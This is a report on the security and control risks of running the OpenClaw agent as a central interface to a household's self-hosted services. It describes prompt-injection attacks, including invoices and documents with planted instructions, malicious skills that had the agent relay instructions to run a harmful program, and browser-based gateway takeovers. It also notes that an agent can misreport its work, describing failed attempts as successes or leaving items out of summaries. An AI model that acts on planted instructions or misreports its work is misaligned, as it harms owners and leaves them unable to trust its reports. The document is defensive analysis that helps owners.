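The percentages show how often people gave each kind of advice. The researchers did not test whether any of it works.

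Reports like these show that users and developers have met, or worry about, certain kinds of weakness, but not that an attacker could exploit each one. The post that gave the paper its title warns that a malicious email "could" steal data or run commands, but doesn't describe an actual attack. Another post passes on a report of more than 900 exposed gateways. The GitHub issues contain more technical evidence, and 137 of the 180 had been closed by the time the researchers collected them. Developers may close an issue because they fixed it or because they decided not to.

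The study can't show how common the problems are either. People with an uneventful set-up have little reason to post about it, and a company may keep an incident private. The screening could also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no relevant ones. But even if 50 in every 10,000 rejected posts were relevant, a sample of 200 would include none of them about 37% of the time. Akhond and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

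### Gateways that anyone on the internet can find

The gateway accepts only local connections by default. Owners can override this deliberately, for example to reach the agent from a phone, or accidentally through a Docker or cloud setting. Anyone who scans the internet can then see the gateway's control panel.

OpenClaw released its first version with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later, Censys, a company that performs such scans, found two exposed panels, and by 7 April it found 85,478, as reported in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports the latest figure, which is lower, at more than 54,000, from a report with data up to July. Over roughly the same period, exposed AI software of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, according to Censys (2026).

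The number of exposed OpenClaw panels fell by about a third while the wider category grew. Better defaults or declining use could explain the fall. A personal notes page titled *OpenClaw* reports that public interest in the project peaked around March and that some users moved to Hermes Agent and other programs.

The ASTELD study cites reports from late March of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet, nearly six times what Censys counted in early April. According to the same reports, attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them, or about 3%, through known flaws. The reports and Censys may have counted different things, since a control panel is only one sign of an OpenClaw installation. The Censys figure is the better guide to exposed panels because it comes from repeated scans by one company.

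An exposed panel may still require a token, and Sabin notes that the scans do not establish whether an attacker could get in. But exposure lets attackers try every newly published flaw against the gateway, and there were six advisories a day in early 2026. The example household would not appear in these counts because it uses a VPN and leaves the gateway on its default setting.

Even when network settings keep the agent off the internet, attackers can still reach it through the owner's browser. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that made OpenClaw take a gateway address from a link, connect to it without asking and send the access token, which could give an attacker full control of the agent. Li and colleagues describe an attack that starts when the owner visits a malicious web page. The page uses the browser to contact a gateway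 on the same computer, which trusted connections from its own machine.

### Skills written by attackers

Attackers could use ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, to get owners to install harmful files. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341, about 12%, as malicious. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

An owner who picked five skills at random from a registry with that share of malicious skills would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.88^5) of getting at least one. But owners don't choose at random. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a later study, found that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, so the risk for a typical owner depended on whether any of the popular skills were malicious.

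The number of malicious skills found rose as more people looked. Li and colleagues report that the security company Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700 skills, and that later reports put the total at 1,184. One attacker was responsible for 354 of them.

Some of these skills contained little that a scanner would recognise as harmful. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed one that supposedly provided stock prices but did nothing with them. Its instructions told the user to download and run an extra program that the skill supposedly needed. That program was harmful, and it was hosted on another website. The agent passed the instructions on to its owner, who had reason to trust them because they came from the agent. The owner ran the program by hand, so OpenClaw's command checks never applied.

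Li and colleagues also mention a weather skill that seemed harmless but stole API keys from the agent's settings file. In the example household, that file could hold about 25 secrets, so such a theft could give a stranger access to the family's documents and photos.

More recent counts are harder to interpret. In June, Koc (2026) assembled the latest public versions of 67,453 skills for *ClawHub Security Signals*. The registry itself had rated only 206 of them (0.3%) "malicious", but another 25,504 (38%) "suspicious". Koc warns against using the data to estimate how many skills are malicious, so the figures don't show that the malicious share fell from 12% to 0.3%.

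The scanners behind such verdicts often disagree. In Koc's data, 82% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one of three scanners. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. User feedback can't make up for this in most cases, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

A scanner's warning is also weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which covers the entire ClawHub registry, distinguishes between them. A detector first flags a skill, then two of the researchers review it by hand, and further tests try to exploit the problem in a sandbox and with a live agent. Koc's 25,504 suspicious skills have only been flagged.

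### When one link is down

An agent can also leave the family without its services when no attacker is involved. A chat request needs at least three things to work at the same time: the chat platform, the gateway and the model provider. Suppose the chat platform is available 99.9% of the time and the other two 99.5% each. If their failures are independent, the share of time when all three work is

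0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.989.

The agent is then available 98.9% of the time and down for about 96 hours a year. The chat platform alone would be down for about 9 hours, and the gateway and the model provider for about 44 hours each. The total assumes that outages are independent, but it would still be about 96 hours if none overlapped. It would be noticeably lower only if many of them coincided.

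For a family that makes 20 requests a day, this means about 80 failed requests a year. Spread evenly, the outages would last 16 minutes a day, which few people would notice. A single four-day outage during a holiday would be much worse, although the annual percentage of downtime would be the same.

The effect on the family depends on whether they have another way to reach each service. Suppose the photo library is itself available 99.5% of the time. For someone who can reach it only through the agent, the library is a fourth component that has to be working.

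| How the family can reach the photo library | What must work | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | photo library | about 44 |
| The agent only | chat platform, gateway, model, photo library | about 139 |
| Either one | photo library | about 44 |

If the app remains available, the family can still see their photos during an agent outage by opening Immich, which is only less convenient than typing a message. If the agent is the only way in, they lose access to the photos for about three times as long. The figure of 139 hours is somewhat too high where the gateway and the photo library share a server, because one hardware failure stops both. If every gateway outage were also a photo library outage, the total would be 96 hours.

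The agent also needs a working internet connection, because Telegram messages have to leave the house and come back even if the sender is sitting next to the server. When the connection fails, the family can still open Immich over the home network or use a wall switch, but the agent can't receive their messages.

Even if a service still has its own interface, the people who need it may be unable to use it when the agent is down. Someone who has asked the agent for documents for a year may no longer know the archive's address or password. If the owner has added family members to the chat but never given them accounts on the services, they have no other way in.

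Scheduled jobs fail less visibly. If the agent stops checking the inbox for messages from school, the family receives no alerts, just as on a day without homework. Similarly, if the example household's uptime monitor reports failures only through the agent, a broken gateway keeps the family from learning of any failure, including the gateway's own. An alert sent through the separate notification service would still arrive.

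Duplicating a component helps only if that component causes much of the downtime. OpenClaw can switch to another model when a call fails. With two independent model providers, each available 99.5% of the time, both would be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year, and the agent's total downtime would fall from 96 hours to about 53. A second chat platform would save at most 9 hours. Most of the remaining downtime comes from the gateway, and a household normally runs only one.

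### Failed updates and backups that depend on the agent

Updates fix flaws but also cause outages. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, according to the notes page. Many users had broken updates around the launch of 2.0 in August. In response, OpenClaw introduced atomic updates, which either complete or leave the previous version running.

This helps when an installation fails partway, but not when the new version installs correctly and then mishandles the owner's services. The owner may then want to go back to the older version, which the move to 2.0 made harder. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the upgrade moves saved conversations to SQLite, a database stored in a file. Before returning to an older release, the owner must use the new version's command-line program to restore the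 archived conversations. Conversations that began after the upgrade do not appear in the older version. Pogorelec advises making a verified backup before upgrading.

Owners who put off updates to avoid such trouble keep known flaws for longer. Since July, OpenClaw has offered monthly versions that receive security and reliability fixes without every new feature. Each is supported for at least a month, so owners who use them still need to update regularly.

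An owner who relies on the agent to manage backups may struggle to restore them when the agent fails. Suppose the agent starts the household's nightly backup, checks the result and is set up to restore it. When an update breaks the gateway, the owner can't ask the agent to restore the previous version because the agent itself is down. If the backup password is in the password manager on the same server, and the owner normally reaches both through the chat, the owner could lose access to the backup even though its files are intact.

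Recovery then requires a server login that does not go through the agent, a backup password stored somewhere that does not depend on the server, and written steps that a person can follow. The owner also needs to have tried those steps. An agent's message that last night's backup succeeded shows only that a program finished, and the files may still be impossible to open.

The age of the backup matters too. If the household keeps seven nightly copies and the owner discovers a fault eight days after an upgrade, every copy dates from after the upgrade. Likewise, if an attacker misled the model into saving unsafe settings two weeks ago, restoring any of the seven copies would bring those settings back. A copy made before each upgrade and kept outside the nightly cycle would solve the first problem, but an owner who doesn't know when an attack began can't choose a safe copy by date alone.

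Backups don't need a language model. A scheduled program can copy the files every night and report any errors through the notification service, and it will keep doing so while the gateway is down. The agent could still answer questions about the backups, but it wouldn't be needed to make or restore them.

### Older components with the same weakness

Home servers had central points of failure before chat agents. Single sign-on lets people log in once to reach many services. A password manager holds the logins for most of them, and an automation server stores credentials to move data between services.

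| Component | When it is down | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | nobody can start a new login through it | the ability to log in as other people |
| Password manager | apps can usually still show saved copies | encrypted passwords, unless the intruder also captures the master password |
| Automation server | scheduled workflows stop | usable credentials for the connected services |
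| Central agent | chat requests and the agent's scheduled jobs stop | usable credentials, saved conversations and a way to give commands |

The password manager's server can store data that it cannot read, because a person unlocks the data when they need it. An automation server or a central agent has to act while its owner is asleep, so it needs credentials that work without a master password. Encrypting those credentials on the disk helps against someone who copies the disk, but less against an intruder who controls the running program.

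The older software most similar to the central agent is n8n, an automation server that connects services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases through workflows that its users design. People now also use it to connect AI agents to other services. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports, based on Censys's findings, that in January 2026 attackers published n8n add-ons that posed as legitimate integrations. At least eight of them collected credentials while workflows were running. The attackers needed only a user to install an add-on on a server that already stored credentials, and didn't have to mislead a model. The malicious OpenClaw skills worked the same way.

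Automation servers are exposed too. Censys found 113,926 n8n servers reachable from the internet, more than twice as many as exposed OpenClaw panels. It could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version. Two-thirds had no protective proxy in front of n8n. As with OpenClaw, an old version number doesn't prove that anyone has broken in, and some of the flaws require particular settings.

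Owners of other automation servers are also slow to update. Owners of exposed servers running Jenkins, which programmers use to build and test software, upgraded them at a rate of 5% to 9% a month, and the rate changed little when new flaws became public. At a constant rate, it would take 7 to 14 months for half of the servers to be upgraded.

People reported more than 80 vulnerabilities in n8n over about nine months, while OpenClaw received 470 advisories in two and a half months, a monthly rate about 20 times as high. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources and OpenClaw attracted a coordinated audit in the first weeks after it became famous. The n8n figures still show that an automation server can leave its users' credentials badly protected even without a chat agent. An owner who already runs n8n and gives a central agent access to it has two programs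 to keep updated, and an intruder in either one may be able to reach the same services.

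## Who controls the services once an agent stands between them and their owner?

Control of the services can shift even if nobody attacks the agent and its software works as designed. The owner in the example household still has the server, the files and the administrator passwords. But other people can now direct the services by messaging the agent, and an outside company may read part of what passes through the agent or stop it from working.

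### Everyone on the allowlist shares the agent's rights

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway. The project supports a gateway for a single operator or for a team whose members trust each other, and advises people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, anyone who operates an agent "can make it do anything that agent can do".

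Members of a family rarely have the same rights in every service. Suppose that before the agent was installed, the owner had accounts on all 20 services, the other parent on 14, a teenager on 8 and a younger child on 4. That makes 46 combinations of person and service. If the owner adds all four people to the allowlist of one agent that uses the owner's credentials, the total rises to 80. People's rights within each service can grow too, as in this example for the teenager.

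| Service | With the teenager's own account | Through the owner's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Photo library | view family albums, add photos | also delete other people's photos |
| Home automation | lamps and heating in one room | every device in the house |
| Location history | own location | everyone's location |
| Household accounts | no access | read and change entries |

The table is for an agent that holds general tokens. Giving the agent a narrow set of named tools instead would limit what the teenager can do, but it would limit the parents equally. If the owner removes the tool for deleting photos because of the children, the owner can't delete photos by chat either.

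The owner could instead write a standing instruction that only the parents may see the accounts. The family would then rely on the model to refuse a persistent teenager. OpenClaw's advice is to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated.

The default settings widen this sharing. OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, and its sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. The project describes this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. With those settings, the teenager can have the agent run a command that reads the household accounts' database, even if the agent has no tool for the accounts. Anyone on the allowlist therefore has about as much access as someone with a login on the server.

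OpenClaw's longer security guide gives owners a rule for agents that several people can message privately: "Never combine shared DMs with broad tool access." The obvious set-up for the example household, with four people messaging an agent that has tools for 20 services, breaks that rule.

### Who can read whose conversations

The guide also recommends a separate conversation for each person. This helps with privacy, but by default an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, search and read every conversation on the gateway. If a teenager asks what the parents discussed with the agent last week, it might therefore reveal what they said. The owner can change a setting to limit each agent, or each conversation, to its own records.

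OpenClaw has roles for named people. According to OpenClaw's *Team setup*, a role determines which conversations and agents a person can use, how much of the gateway they can control and whether their work must run in a sandbox. The project says roles are off unless the owner sets them up, and describes them as a way to organise people who already trust each other. In the guide's example, a guest can still read every shared conversation, including tool results. If the family signs in with one shared password, the software treats all four people as the owner.

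The person who runs the server can also learn more about everyone else, because anyone who can read the server's disk can read the saved conversations. An administrator could already open most of the family's files, but the conversations also record what people wanted to know and when. A teenager who would previously have just opened a medical letter in the document archive might now ask the agent to explain it, and a parent who runs the server could read the question and the answer. In the browser interface, people with read access can see when others are online and when they were last active.

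All this depends on trust, which can change when a couple separates or an employee leaves. Members of a small team also often need different access rights. If a sports club adds the agent to its group chat and gives it the treasurer's credentials, every member allowed to message the agent can ask about payments. Under OpenClaw's guidance, a shared company agent is acceptable if all its users belong to the same trust boundary, and the agent has its own machine and accounts and handles only business matters. That would rule out the club's agent unless every member may see the payments.

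Anthropic's own team agent works differently. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the agent has its own accounts, which an administrator sets up, and that permissions belong to a channel instead of a person. The club could give the payment tools only to the committee's channel. Whoever admits people to that channel would then decide who can use the tools.

### What the model provider receives

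If the household uses a hosted model, the model's provider receives the whole context each time the agent calls the model. For the boiler request, that includes the invoice with the family's name and address, and the tool descriptions, which indicate what services the family runs. The provider does not receive documents the agent never opens.

The model provider sees parts of the family's calendar and files, along with the reason the family wanted them. Without an agent, a calendar host would see only appointments, and a file host only files. At 20 requests a day, the model provider receives about 7,300 a year, and it can revise the account terms that determine how long it keeps them.

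Some of the text sent to the provider comes from people who never agreed to use the agent. By default, OpenClaw includes quoted replies and earlier messages from a group chat, even if their writers are not on the allowlist. If the owner replies to a neighbour's message and asks the agent to arrange a visit, the neighbour's words go to the provider as well.

Owners can keep some processing at home. Lambert converts speech to text with a small model on the home server, so Anthropic receives the words but not the recording. Lambert acknowledges that this still shares data with one AI company, but considers it an acceptable balance.

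### When the provider changes the rules

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans to power OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had announced the change late the day before. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that owners could still use the same models with OpenClaw, but had to pay according to usage. Cherny said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the usage patterns of such tools and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

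The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that an agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access, while the subscription cost $200 a month. Some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage.

One detailed account gives a lower but still prohibitive bill. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports using an agent for coding, reviewing documents and summarising large archives, and calculates that this would cost $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to seven times the subscription.

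Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then shutting out open source. Both sides had commercial interests, since Steinberger had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier. Later in April, Anthropic suspended his Claude account over "suspicious" activity and restored it within hours. According to dev.ua, citing TechCrunch, an Anthropic engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

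Anthropic kept changing its terms for outside agents. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that in May the company announced subscribers could use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the company paused this change on 15 June, so outside applications draw on the ordinary subscription limits for now. On 7 October it added monthly API credits to some plans. An owner who planned a household budget around a Claude subscription would have had to reconsider it four times in about six months.

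OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page warns that Anthropic can change billing and limits without a new OpenClaw release. Anthropic also forbids outside developers from routing requests through their users' subscription credentials and tells them to use API keys instead. An API key avoids the uncertainty about subscriptions, but the provider still sets the price.

Google went further in February 2026. Subscribers to its $250-a-month AI Ultra plan had connected OpenClaw using their login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google disabled accounts without warning, because the extra traffic had degraded the service for others. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said people lost access only to that product, but some users said Google had disabled their entire accounts. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) also mentions wider account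 restrictions in some cases, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little independent support. On 27 February, Google readmitted everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the ban on using an Antigravity login with OpenClaw and recommended an API key instead.

In the example household, losing the model account would stop the chat but leave all 20 services running. Few self-hosters run their own mail server, so many central agents probably read a mailbox that a company hosts. Owners could lose more if the same company also provides their model. If the disputed reports about Google are right, an owner who breaks a rule about the model could also lose their email, and with it the ability to reset other passwords.

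Switching providers can be quick. The Forrester writer used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to send the agent's calls to Kimi 2.5 instead of Claude. The cost fell by a factor of about 20, to roughly $1.25–$2.50 a day. The writer kept the Claude subscription for serious coding but found that a light personal assistant didn't need Anthropic's larger models.

### Running an open-weight model instead

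Kimi 2.5 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters. The owner can run such a model at home with suitable hardware or choose among companies that host it. The developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Hardware is the main obstacle to replacing the hosted model at home. Lambert estimates that doing so would take a $5,000 server. The Forrester writer considered a gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card, and found that Mac Studios with 256 GB of memory had a waiting list of about five months.

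Whether the server pays for itself depends on the model it replaces. A household that makes 20 requests a day, each using 60,000 tokens like the longer version of the boiler request, uses about 36 million tokens a month.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Input cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $3.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a European host | €0.18 | €6.48 |
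| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $144 |

These figures exclude the model's replies and the discounts for repeated text. At Haiku's price, a $5,000 server would take more than a century to pay for itself, even with free electricity. At the Forrester writer's $25 to $50 a day, it would take three to seven months, if a local model could do the same work. For a light user, the reason to run a model at home is therefore privacy or independence.

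Local models can handle household jobs. The best one in Rai's tests completed nearly every task, but another of similar size failed almost half of them, so owners can't judge a model by its size. Rai's machine had about five times as much memory as the gaming card.

The evidence on prompt injection is less reassuring for small models. In the LivePI tests on OpenClaw, which used models that are now out of date, two open-weight models too large for a gaming card, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, did about as well overall as the three closed ones. But Kimi followed some of the malicious instructions planted in documents, while Claude Opus 4.6 followed none. A switch like the Forrester writer's could therefore save money but make the agent easier to mislead. OpenClaw advises teams to use a strong, recent model because, it says, such models resist injection much better. Moving to a small local model may keep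 an owner's data away from a provider but make it easier for an attacker to steal.

A hosted open-weight model avoids the hardware problem. *Selfhosting my AI chats* (Else, 2026) describes running the chat program on a home server and using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the European service Cortecs.ai. Else's settings allow only EU hosts that promise to retain no data. If one host raises its price or closes the account, Else can move to another and keep the same model. A Claude user could do this only among the companies that Anthropic allows to sell Claude.

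The text still leaves the house, and Else can't check that a host deletes it. The set-up also involves several companies, since Cortecs.ai passes requests to the host and Brave handles web searches. Else uses the set-up for chatting, so it doesn't show how well the model would operate 20 services.

### What the software's maintainers decide

OpenClaw's maintainers don't hold the household's credentials, but they decide how the agent behaves unless the owner intervenes. When they change a default, it can affect every connected service, whereas a change by Immich's developers affects photos. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 changed many parts of the software at once, including installation, memory, skills, automations, plugins and security.

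Updates can also change what people are allowed to do. In OpenClaw, the person responsible for a conversation could once archive or restore it, even if someone else had started it. After an upgrade, only the creator or an administrator could do so, even for existing conversations. The restriction was small and arguably sensible, but the maintainers made the decision for every household that installed the update.

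The choice of model can change in a similar way. OpenClaw lets owners write a short name such as "opus" in their settings, and the maintainers decide which version it stands for. That name now selects Opus 5.5, while owners who wrote out an exact version keep that version. With the newer model, software can no longer force the use of a particular tool, so OpenClaw makes the tool optional and tells owners to put the requirement in the prompt. If the household had a job that had to check the calendar before sending a reminder, the model would now decide whether to follow that instruction.

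People who write skills have narrower but more immediate influence. When a skill's text changes on disk, OpenClaw can load the new version at the agent's next turn, in the middle of a conversation. The project therefore tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and limit who can change them. Even a well-meant edit to an email skill can change how the agent handles every message.

OpenClaw's maintainers also decide what counts as a security flaw. They normally close a report about prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a login, a policy or the sandbox. That may partly explain why so few of the project's advisories concerned text that the model reads.

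Because OpenClaw is open source, owners can stay on an old version or change the code themselves. Few could keep that up alone, and old versions have known flaws. OpenAI employs the project's creator and has promised to keep supporting it. OpenClaw still works with models from Anthropic and several other companies, so owners can switch.

### What the owner can still do without the agent

The Forrester writer had used OpenClaw for only a few weeks when Anthropic changed its terms, but admits, "I have become dependent on this service". The writer had replaced separate iPhone apps for exercise and diet with the agent because it kept the history and offered encouragement. Changing the model didn't erase that history. But if the writer stopped using the agent, there would be no app to go back to, and the records would be in the agent's memory instead of a program designed to display them.

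Owners can similarly lose their knowledge of the server. An owner who sets the heating by hand has to open Home Assistant, and also sees the weekly schedule there and perhaps a sensor with a flat battery. After a year of asking the agent instead, the owner may not know which rule controls the bedroom. Someone who has an agent write the connections between services may never have known how they work. Lambert built the phone app without writing any code but reviewed every function, which takes time but gives Lambert a better chance of repairing the app without help.

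The owner also depends on the agent's account of its own work. After the boiler request, the agent might report that all three jobs are done, but the model can overlook an error or describe an attempt as a success. A wrong calendar entry is easy to spot, but omissions are harder to find, because an owner who reads only the agent's summary of the inbox can't tell that it left out a letter from the school.

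Occasional checks are likely to miss rare errors. If the agent misreports 2% of its jobs and the owner checks ten at random, the chance of finding no error is 0.98^10, or about 82%. With 50 checks it is still about 36%. Checking every job would use up most of the time the agent saves, so it makes more sense to check the jobs where an unnoticed mistake would do serious harm.

OpenClaw also doesn't guarantee that its records of who took part in a conversation are complete, because it writes them in the background to avoid delaying replies. If the parents want to know which child asked the agent to unlock the back door, they may not be able to find out from the list of participants.

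### Compared with the assistants that AI companies sell

Lambert built the app as an alternative to Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dot and Anthropic's Duet, personal assistants that run all the time, collect information about their users and act without being asked. Lambert objects that their users give the companies a great deal of data and find it increasingly hard to leave. With the home-built app, Lambert keeps control of the data and the connections to the services, and could replace the hosted model with another company's.

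The events of April support this argument. When Anthropic changed its terms, the Forrester writer switched to a different model and kept the agent, its memory and its tools. Customers of a finished assistant can't do that if its maker raises the price or closes their account, because the maker supplies both the model and the rest of the assistant.

But someone who already hosts their own services could also have used them without an agent. No AI company would then see the boiler invoice, and no change in subscription terms would matter. For the many people who self-host mainly for privacy or independence, a central agent with a hosted model brings back the kind of company they were trying to avoid, and lets it see across services they had kept separate. In Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, a security analyst describes almost installing OpenClaw,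 then deciding that a personal calendar and mailbox didn't justify giving an agent that much access.

The two arguments compare the central agent with different alternatives. It leaves the owner with more control than Muse or Dot, but less than running 20 services without an agent. How much less depends on what the owner gives up to use it. Lambert's app would still show the news, events and server alerts if every model provider closed the account, because most of it runs without a model. An owner who had replaced those screens with a chat would have to rebuild them first.

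## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what convenience does each cost?

The least inconvenient safeguard is a written rule telling the model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages. digitalknk's *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a user's guide to protecting a personal agent, includes such rules but adds, "Prompt text alone is not a boundary." Yue's instruction to wait, for example, disappeared when the conversation was shortened. Safeguards outside the model avoid that weakness, but each makes a central agent less convenient.

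### Separate accounts, read-only tokens and named tools

The owner can create an account for the agent on each service, give it only the rights the agent needs, and store that account's token instead of the owner's. The service then rejects any request that exceeds those rights, whether it results from a planted instruction or a misunderstanding.

In Virtualization Howto's *I Connected AI to My Home Lab*, Brandon Lee gives an agent read-only access at first and adds rights one task at a time. In Lee's example, a request to find snapshots (saved states of a virtual machine) older than 30 days is worded almost the same as a request to delete them, but only the second needs permission to change anything. Most of the jobs Lee gives an agent are questions, such as which containers are unhealthy. Lee also gives the agent's account a recognisable name, so its actions are distinguishable from Lee's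 in the logs.

If the example household's agent may read all 20 services but change only the calendar and the home automation, it can no longer send anything through email, the notification service or the family website. Data can then leave only through the calendar. The number of routes for theft falls from 240 to 5 × 12 × 1 = 60, and the number of ways for outsiders' text to cause damage falls from 100 to 5 × 2 = 10. If the calendar tool can create entries but not invite guests, no routes for theft remain, and the boiler request still works.

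The agent could still enter a wrong date or heating setting. Its read access also needs limits, starting with the password manager, whose contents could otherwise reach a hosted model's provider.

The family can no longer use chat to send email, publish on the website or tidy photos. The owner also has to set up the accounts, which would take more than three hours for 20 accounts at ten minutes each. A service without read-only permissions would need a set of named tools in front of it.

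HomeButler (2026), a small open-source program, offers a fixed set of commands for managing the server instead of a shell. It can list containers, show their logs, restart them and check for missing backups. An agent can use it through an MCP server without a login to the machine. But HomeButler's full list of commands also includes "stop", "restore" and "purge", which deletes an application with all its data, so the owner should check which commands the agent can call.

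One setup the HomeButler project suggests is to have OpenClaw run HomeButler's commands from a chat, which requires OpenClaw's shell tool. Unless the owner restricts that tool to HomeButler, the agent still has full shell access.

Docker's MCP Toolkit lets an owner group MCP servers into profiles and choose which AI program can use each profile. Lee suggests a read-only profile for everyday questions and an administrator profile for the rare times the agent has to change something. This adds an extra step before each change. The owner should also start a new conversation when switching profiles, because text the agent read under the first could otherwise still be in its context under the second.

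### Home Assistant's access settings

Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools in the platform's own MCP integration. The "Device control" set can read and control only the devices and sensors that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set, which only an administrator account can use, can read everything, including logs and history, and perform any action.

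The integration has a main address, where three settings determine what an AI program can do.

| Setting for the main address | In a new set-up | What it does when on |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | on | offers every set, including sets that other integrations add later |
| Require an administrator account | on | refuses ordinary accounts |
| Read-only | off | leaves out every tool that can change something |

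The middle setting keeps other family members from connecting their own AI programs, but it also requires the agent to use an administrator account. An owner who accepts the defaults therefore gives the agent that account and a tool that can perform any action the account allows.

Each set of tools also has its own address, which ignores all three settings and is never read-only. If the owner makes the main address read-only and later pastes the Device control address into the agent's settings, the agent can control devices again.

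Two owners with the same version of Home Assistant can have different defaults. In set-ups that existed before the first two settings did, both stay off, so connected programs keep the tools their owners chose. The documentation doesn't give the release that widened the defaults, but the change probably came between June and October, perhaps in version 2026.10. In June, the Android Authority reviewer's connection could switch devices but not change the configuration, as if it offered only Device control. On 12 October, Grumiaux (2026), in *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison*, linked easier access for ChatGPT and Claude to version 2026.10 and advised owners to check some settings first.

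In the safest arrangement for the example household, the owner gives the agent an ordinary account, turns off the first two settings, selects only Device control, and exposes the lamps and the heating but not the door lock. Even if someone later turned on all the tools, the agent's account could not use the set that can perform any action. A planted invoice could still lead the agent to turn off the heating in January, but not to unlock the door.

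With this arrangement, the family may lose voice control of the lock too, because the agent and the voice assistants share one list of exposed devices. The agent also can't audit the whole installation the way Claude did for the Android Authority reviewer. For an audit, the owner could temporarily open the second set with the read-only setting on.

The choice of AI program also affects whether Home Assistant must be reachable from the internet. Claude requires this because it connects from Anthropic's servers, even when the owner uses the desktop program. The example household would therefore have to give up its rule of allowing access only through the VPN. A gateway running at home can use Home Assistant's local address, which avoids exposing it to the internet.

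### Approving actions

Some actions are useful enough to allow but too serious for the model to take without a person's approval. Requiring approval can stop an attack or a misunderstanding, provided the person reads the request and recognises the problem.

Lee would require approval for deleting, wiping, shutting down, changing permissions or networking, replacing credentials and overwriting configuration. That list suits a server, but a household also needs approval for actions that send data out or affect the building, such as emailing a new address, publishing a page, inviting an outside guest and unlocking a door. Without these added checks, an attacker could steal the tax papers without triggering an approval request.

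The number of prompts depends on which actions the owner chooses to approve by hand. Suppose the family's 20 daily requests take three tool calls each, and 15 of those 60 calls change something, but only two are on the combined list above. Suppose also that one harmful action a month reaches a prompt.

| What the owner must approve | Prompts per day | Reading time at 15 seconds each | Harmful share |
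|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 60 | 15 minutes | 1 in 1,825 |
| Every change | 15 | about 4 minutes | 1 in 456 |
| Only actions on the list | 2 | 30 seconds | 1 in 61 |

Under the first rule, an owner would approve harmless calls for a month between harmful ones and would probably stop reading the requests. *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (Holloran, 2026) describes a programmer facing the fortieth request of an afternoon to run the same test command, and argues that approval prompts will not contain an agent. Many programs make this worse by letting users skip repeated prompts. Claude, for example, asks before it uses a Home Assistant tool unless the owner chooses to always allow it.

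Some survey evidence suggests that people review an agent's actions less carefully than its other output. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how many harmful actions respondents let through.

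Fewer prompts also mean less waiting. If only the owner can approve an action, a teenager's request may have to wait until the owner checks their phone, and a job that needs approval at 3 a.m. will wait until morning. The fixed-rule defence in the LivePI test would interrupt this family about as often as the option in the last row of the table.

OpenClaw has made it harder to reuse an approval for something else. Even before version 2.0, an approval for a command on a paired device covered only that exact command, in the same folder and with the same program, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) says that since version 2.0, approvals are also tied to the request, session and person that received them. TechSpot reports that one-time approvals now expire if an automation changes its behaviour. If the owner approves a nightly job that copies photos and the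 agent later edits the job to delete them too, the old approval no longer applies.

An approved command can still change any file that the agent's account can change. The approval prompt also has to show the owner the real values. A prompt with only "send tax papers to the accountant" is much less useful than one that shows the address.

### Reviewing proposed changes

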